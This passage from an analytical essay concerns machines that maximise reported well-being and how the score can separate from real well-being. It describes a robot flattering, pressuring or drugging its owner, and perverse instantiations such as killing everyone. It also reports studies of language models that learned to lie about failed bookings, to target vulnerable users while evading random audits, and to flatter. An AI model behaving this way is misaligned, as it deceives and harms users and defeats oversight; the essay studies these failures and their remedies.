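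Influence is not bad in itself. The therapy programme was supposed to change patients' answers by helping them with their pain. The risk depends on how many other ways a machine has to get better answers. The therapy programme had few, because it had only three prepared sessions. A video app can learn what each user approves of on a tired evening, and a chat assistant can learn to flatter, because people often rate agreement highly. Both also get far more feedback than the therapy programme did, so they can find these methods much faster.

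The household robot that Cloos imagined would receive even fewer answers than the therapy programme, since it has only one owner to ask, but it could talk to that owner all day, arrange the house and decide whom to let in. The therapy trial gives little evidence that such a robot would be safe, because the trial's safeguards depended on the programme having few choices and on other people checking the results.

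## How raising a score can separate it from well-being

Nearly all the evidence that answers track feelings comes from studies in which nobody was trying to raise the answers. A researcher running a life satisfaction survey gains nothing when someone answers 9 rather than 6. But a machine that maximises the score will repeat whatever produced the 9, whether or not it made anyone's life better. The fourth premise of the argument for reported well-being is that answers keep tracking experience even when a machine is trying to raise them.

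### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart worked at the Bank of England, which was trying to manage the British economy partly through the quantity of money. Some statistical relations that had looked stable stopped holding once the Bank relied on them. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) generalized that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

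A measure used as a target becomes unreliable when there is an easier way to raise it than by raising the thing it stands for. A thermometer is a good guide to the warmth of a room as long as people raise the reading only by heating the room. If someone is paid for high readings, they can hold a match under the thermometer instead. Goodhart's law doesn't mean that every target fails, however. If the only way to pass an exam is to learn the subject, students who aim for a high mark will learn the subject.

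### Ten units of effort

Suppose a household robot has ten units of effort a month, which it can divide between caring for its owner and influencing his answers. A unit of care raises both his well-being and his score by 0.2. A unit of influence raises the score by 0.3 and lowers his well-being by 0.05, perhaps because constant flattery gradually spoils his friendships. If the robot spends m units on influence and the rest on care, then

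score gain = 0.2(10 − m) + 0.3m = 2 + 0.1m

well-being gain = 0.2(10 − m) − 0.05m = 2 − 0.25m

| Care | Influence | Gain in score | Gain in well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

A robot that maximises the score puts all ten units into influence, which raises the score by 3 points and lowers its owner's well-being by half a point. While the robot only gave care, the score and well-being agreed perfectly, so a researcher who checked the questionnaire at that stage would have found nothing wrong with it. Once the robot starts to influence the answers, each extra 0.1 points of score comes with a loss of 0.25 points of well-being.

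The change can also be sudden. If a unit of influence raised the score by only 0.19, the robot would give only care. At 0.21, it would use only influence, which would raise the score by 2.1 points instead of 2.0. A slightly more persuasive version of the robot could turn a gain in well-being of 2 into a loss of 0.5, and tests of the older version would not have revealed the problem.

In practice, returns usually diminish, so the change is more gradual. If each further unit of influence adds 0.03 less to the score than the one before (0.30, 0.27, 0.24, 0.21, 0.18), the robot spends four units on influence and six on care. The score then rises by 2.22 and well-being by 1. Compared with spending all ten units on care, this raises the score by an extra 0.22 points but halves the benefit to the owner.

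### Ways of getting a better answer

One way to influence a score is to change who answers. If five people rate their lives at 8 and five at 4, the average is 6. Without the five unhappy people it is 8, although nobody is better off. An app can raise its average by driving away dissatisfied users, and a clinic can do so by discharging patients who don't improve. Aliman and Kester describe an extreme case in which a machine meant to make everyone flourish secretly commits genocide until the few uninformed people left in later generations all flourish. Using a sum instead of an average removes the reward for losing anyone whose score is above zero. But a sum also rises when more people answer, so the machine could raise it by finding more respondents without helping anyone.

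Even if its owner answers honestly, a machine can also raise his score by choosing when to ask or by arranging how a period ends. If his mood averages 5 over the week and reaches 8 on Friday evenings, asking him then adds three points to the score. People looking back on an episode can give extra weight to how it ended, so serving his favourite dinner on the last day of the month could improve his answer about all thirty days.

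Lowering expectations may be even easier. If satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they expected, lowering their expectations by a point raises it as much as improving their lives by a point. A robot could tell its owner every morning that most men his age are lonelier and sicker than he is. He might then only change what he means by a 7, which would make his answer misleading. Or he might stop being disappointed and really feel better. Few of the widows Sen discusses near Calcutta described their health as ill or indifferent, which suggests how far expectations can fall even without a machine to lower them.

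The robot could also raise the score by pleasing its owner or putting pressure on him. It could praise him just before the questionnaire, or tell him that the manufacturer replaces robots with low scores. It could follow every low answer with twenty more questions until he learned to tick 9 to avoid them.

Finally, a machine can change the feeling itself, with a drug or an electrode. This isn't wrong in general, since doctors do it every day with painkillers and antidepressants. But if a robot secretly drugs a man's coffee, he may also report a 9, and the report may accurately describe how he feels.

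### When nothing is wrong with the answer

We can separate these cases by imagining that Edgeworth's perfect instrument exists and has recorded everyone's pleasure and pain from moment to moment.

| How the score rose | Is the answer true? | What the complete record would show |
|---|---|---|
| Different people answered | Yes | The suffering of those who left, and an end to the pleasures of those who died |
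| The machine chose the moment or the ending | True of the moment, not of the whole period | The rest of the week |
| Expectations fell | Only if the person feels better | No gain, if only the standard changed |
| The person felt flattered or pressed | Often not | Less pleasure than reported |
| A drug or electrode changed the feeling | Yes, if it worked | A real gain |

Better measurement could in principle expose every distortion in the first four rows, but not the drug in the coffee, because in that case the measurement is accurate. Judging that something has gone wrong there requires a view about what makes a life go well, or about what people may do to each other.

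A Benthamite can object that the drug in the coffee may wear off, cause an illness, or leave the man too contented to look after his children. These objections all concern pain or lost pleasure, so if the drug has none of these effects, a Benthamite has to count it as a success. A preference theorist can object that the man never wanted the drug, just as most people don't want Nozick's experience machine. Someone who thinks people have a right to decide what goes into their bodies can object without any theory of welfare.

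The electrode may be a weaker case than the drug. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains, which people later called pleasure centres. If Berridge is right that wanting and liking can separate, some of this stimulation may have made the rats want more without giving them much pleasure. A person with such an electrode might keep asking for more current but enjoy very little of it. A machine that treated those requests as a sign of happiness would then be mistaken even on Bentham's view that happiness consists of pleasure and the absence of pain.

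### "Make us happy"

Writers on AI safety have long used such cases to show the danger of a machine that takes its goal literally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine fulfilling its goal in a way that the people who set the goal never intended. Aliman and Kester collect examples from Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A machine with the goal "make us smile" paralyses people's faces into permanent smiles, and one with the goal "make us happy" implants electrodes in their brains. Two other machines have the goal of making all people happy. One kills everybody, so that no unhappy people remain, and the other lobotomises everyone.

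These machines make different mistakes. The frozen smile is a false sign of happiness, like a 9 that somebody ticks under pressure. The electrodes might produce real pleasure. Whether a machine would kill everyone depends on how its goal is written. Killing everyone would make the sentence "everyone is happy" true, because nobody would be left to be unhappy, but it would reduce total happiness to zero. A machine that maximised the total would therefore avoid it as long as people's lives contained more pleasure than pain.

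Aliman and Kester first reply that the problem lies in the choice of goal, because psychologists treat happiness as only one part of well-being. One common definition, PERMA, has five parts: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. People with frozen faces, electrodes or lobotomies would probably not have all five.

They concede that this does not rule out killing everyone or the secret genocide. So their second step is the utility function that counts both a plan's result and people's present horror at the plan.

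This answers the examples as stated, but it has gaps. Researchers usually measure PERMA with questionnaires, so a machine might raise all five scores by the same means it would use to raise one. The second step works only for plans that somebody has described to the people whose horror is supposed to count against them. Aliman and Kester admit that nobody can collect reactions to every possible future and that the function will be an approximation. A maximiser that searches millions of plans for high values will tend to find those that the approximation overrates. A machine could also raise the value of a bad plan by describing it attractively or getting people used to it.

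Hibbard (2015) calls that last problem "corrupting the reward generator" and proposes a remedy in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. His design, which he describes as "collectivist and intrusive", uses a utility function that evaluates what happens at one time from the perspective of people at another time. If the robot's owner as he was in January judges the events of June, then drugging or flattering him in March doesn't raise the score. The drawback is that his January perspective still determines the score even where he has learned something since. If the robot takes him to the opera in March and he comes to love it, his old indifference still counts. Hibbard also discusses systems that adapt to changing human values, but any such updating gives the machine some reason to influence how those values change.

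If training rewards a high score, a machine can know exactly what its users mean by "happy" and still learn to do something else. The thermometer problem therefore isn't resolved by another objection to these examples, which is that a highly intelligent machine would know what people mean. Aliman and Kester agree with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that perverse instantiation does not seem to be a general fact about intelligent machines, and they may be right.

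### Flattery learned from approval

The best evidence so far that raising a score can separate it from well-being comes from language models trained on people's approval. By 2023, researchers had documented the resulting sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery.

In an early experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) took a small model that had already been through safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one task, users asked for a booking and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to discourage users from taking the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another task, users confided that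 they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.

Most real people would not reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to identify those users and gave them harmful advice, but behaved properly with the rest. Anyone who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have missed it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration.

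The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so. Williams and colleagues wrote descriptions of the simulated users that hinted they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the model could read those descriptions. They also call one of their other tasks unrealistic.

In a milder case involving real users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy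 in check. The ratings may therefore not have been the only cause.

OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the new version because users had responded well. The user trial was separate from the training, but it also measured approval, so it had the same weakness.

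### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how common sycophancy is and how it affects users. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the 11 language models they tested endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed the action in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as deception or forgery. In one case that The Decoder describes, somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that people are supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

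The models included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, which are no longer current, so the percentages may not hold for today's assistants. The effects on users depend less on the particular model. Cheng and colleagues measured them in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of live chat with a model that the researchers had set either to endorse or to criticise their behaviour. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version on scales from 1 to 7.

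| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone made no detectable difference to how people judged the conflict. Neither did telling them that it came from a human or an AI, although they trusted it less when told it came from an AI.

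A developer who maximised ratings of quality, or the number of users who come back, would choose the flattering version in all three experiments. This matches the pattern in the effort model, except that Cheng and colleagues did not measure well-being. They measured intentions after a single reply or conversation, and some people may be happier if they don't apologise. They also compared endorsement only with disapproval, leaving out a neutral adviser because readers tended to take neutral replies as agreement. The results don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so the critical model must sometimes have been wrong. The experiments are strong evidence that approval can rise while something that matters to other people gets worse, but only indirect evidence that the users end up worse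 off.

### Which remedy stops what

The simplest remedy is to ask later. Someone who enjoyed a flattering conversation may see it differently after three weeks of not speaking to his sister. If influence initially adds 0.3 points per unit to the robot's score but only 0.1 by the time of the question, while care still adds 0.2, the robot will give only care. Delay also helps against a well-timed question or a pleasant ending. It does little about lowered expectations, which can last for years, and it gives unhappy people more time to drop out before anyone asks them. A machine that is rewarded a month later will also favour flattery whose effects last a month.

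Designers can also keep a survey out of training and use it only as a check, as the pain-therapy trial did with its telephone interviews. If the trained score rises and the independent one does not, something is wrong. This check works best for detecting flattery and pressure, provided that other people ask the questions. Lowered expectations would distort both surveys, because they affect how the owner answers any questionnaire.

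The independent survey also becomes a less reliable check the more developers use it to choose between versions of an assistant. Suppose they test 20 equally good versions and release the one with the best survey result. If the typical error in each result is 0.1 points, chance alone will on average make the winner appear about 0.19 points better than it is. If some versions also inflate people's answers, this selection will favour them.

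Several measures together are harder to inflate than one. Suppose the robot's objective is the average of the questionnaire and a second measure, which care raises by the same amount but influence doesn't affect. A unit of influence then adds only (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15 points, less than a unit of care. But if the second measure is another questionnaire, which influence raises by 0.2, the average rises by 0.25 and influence again adds more than care. The second measure should therefore fail in different ways from the first, as sleep records or reports from friends might. Even so, a drug that makes a man cheerful, sociable and a sound sleeper would raise all of these measures.

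Strict limits on what the machine may do can completely block some ways of raising the score without raising well-being. Someone other than the machine can set the date of the questionnaire and the list of respondents, and count everyone on the original list, including those who have since left or died. The robot can be forbidden to give its owner drugs without a doctor. In the effort model, capping influence at two units limits the loss of well-being to half a point, leaving a gain of 1.5. A cap is much harder to enforce on a chat assistant, because the same sentence may both comfort and flatter someone. Williams and colleagues used a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some tasks, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation.

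People could also have the power to overrule the machine. This protects an owner who notices that his robot is pressuring him and dislikes it. It helps much less against flattery, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering adviser more highly and were keener to use it again. It may not help at all against the electrode, because the owner may be the one asking for more current.

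A more fundamental change is to make the machine uncertain about its objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that machines should not be certain what people want and should treat human behaviour as evidence about it. A high score would then be evidence of well-being, not the goal itself. Suppose a robot assigns a 50% probability to its owner being content. A content owner gives a high answer 80% of the time and a discontented one 20% of the time, so a high answer raises the probability to 80%. If the robot presses him until he gives a high answer 95% of the time in either state, the same answer leaves the probability at 50%. A robot that accounted for this would gain nothing from pressing him. But it would need a correct model of how people come to give their answers, and some idea of what it is uncertain about. It can't learn from the answers alone whether the pleasure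 from an electrode should count towards well-being.

A modest version of the idea is to do nothing when the benefit is doubtful. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose that an app for places to go should make a suggestion only if

P(enjoyment − cost of travel ≥ 0) ≥ α

where α is a level of confidence that the designer chooses. Suppose the app expects a restaurant across town to bring 6 units of enjoyment for 5 units of travel, and a nearby café to bring 4 for 1, and that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The chance that the trip is worth it is about 69% for the restaurant and 93% for the café. With α at 80%, the app may suggest the café but not the restaurant, even if the restaurant gets better ratings. Uğurel and Yabe test such rules on simulated travellers, whose true enjoyment they know. A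 real app would have to estimate it, probably from ratings, and if the app had influenced those ratings it would be confident in the wrong places.

### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues combine several of these remedies in a proposal for chat assistants. They want every provider to offer at least one widely available mode that is trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would opt in to this mode, and the default would still be trained in the ordinary way.

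Users would choose the assistant's role. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, based on the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it or switch roles. It should also watch for patterns across conversations, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and respond by slowing down or suggesting outside help.

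Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring well-being through voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and a questionnaire version of PERMA, and outcomes specific to the decision at hand. Researchers would first use these measures only for evaluation, and later for training if they prove valid. Since follow-up answers are scarce, the proposal includes three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view. The second is a model that predicts the outcome from part of a conversation. The third compares whole series of conversations by their results, ranking higher those that end in less regret or greater clarity.

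Someone might ask week after week whether a date who has stopped replying is still interested. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer each time, and a rater who sees only one exchange will approve of it. Only a measure that covers the whole period can show that these answers have delayed the person in facing the situation honestly.

Critics might say that such measurement is noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues reply that it should be voluntary and minimal, and that engagement and retention already shape people's lives without anyone checking the effects. They answer the charge of paternalism with choice and transparency, though they accept that defaults and labels can steer people even in an opt-in mode. They also argue that better product design is not enough, because a model trained for approval would keep working against it.

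This is a better objective than the next thumbs-up, but every part of it is still a proxy. An assistant can invite people to see the other side in every reply until the invitation means nothing. A predictor trained on past conversations may fail on the unusual ones that training then produces. Regret can fall because the assistant convinces the user that nothing better was possible. Anderson and colleagues want explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement but don't explain how to detect the subtler kinds.

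Their paper is a position statement and reports no trial of such a mode. A provider could run one by randomly delaying access for half of the people who ask for the mode and having an outside group survey both halves some months later. The trial could miss the people who most want to hear that they are right, because they might never ask for the mode.
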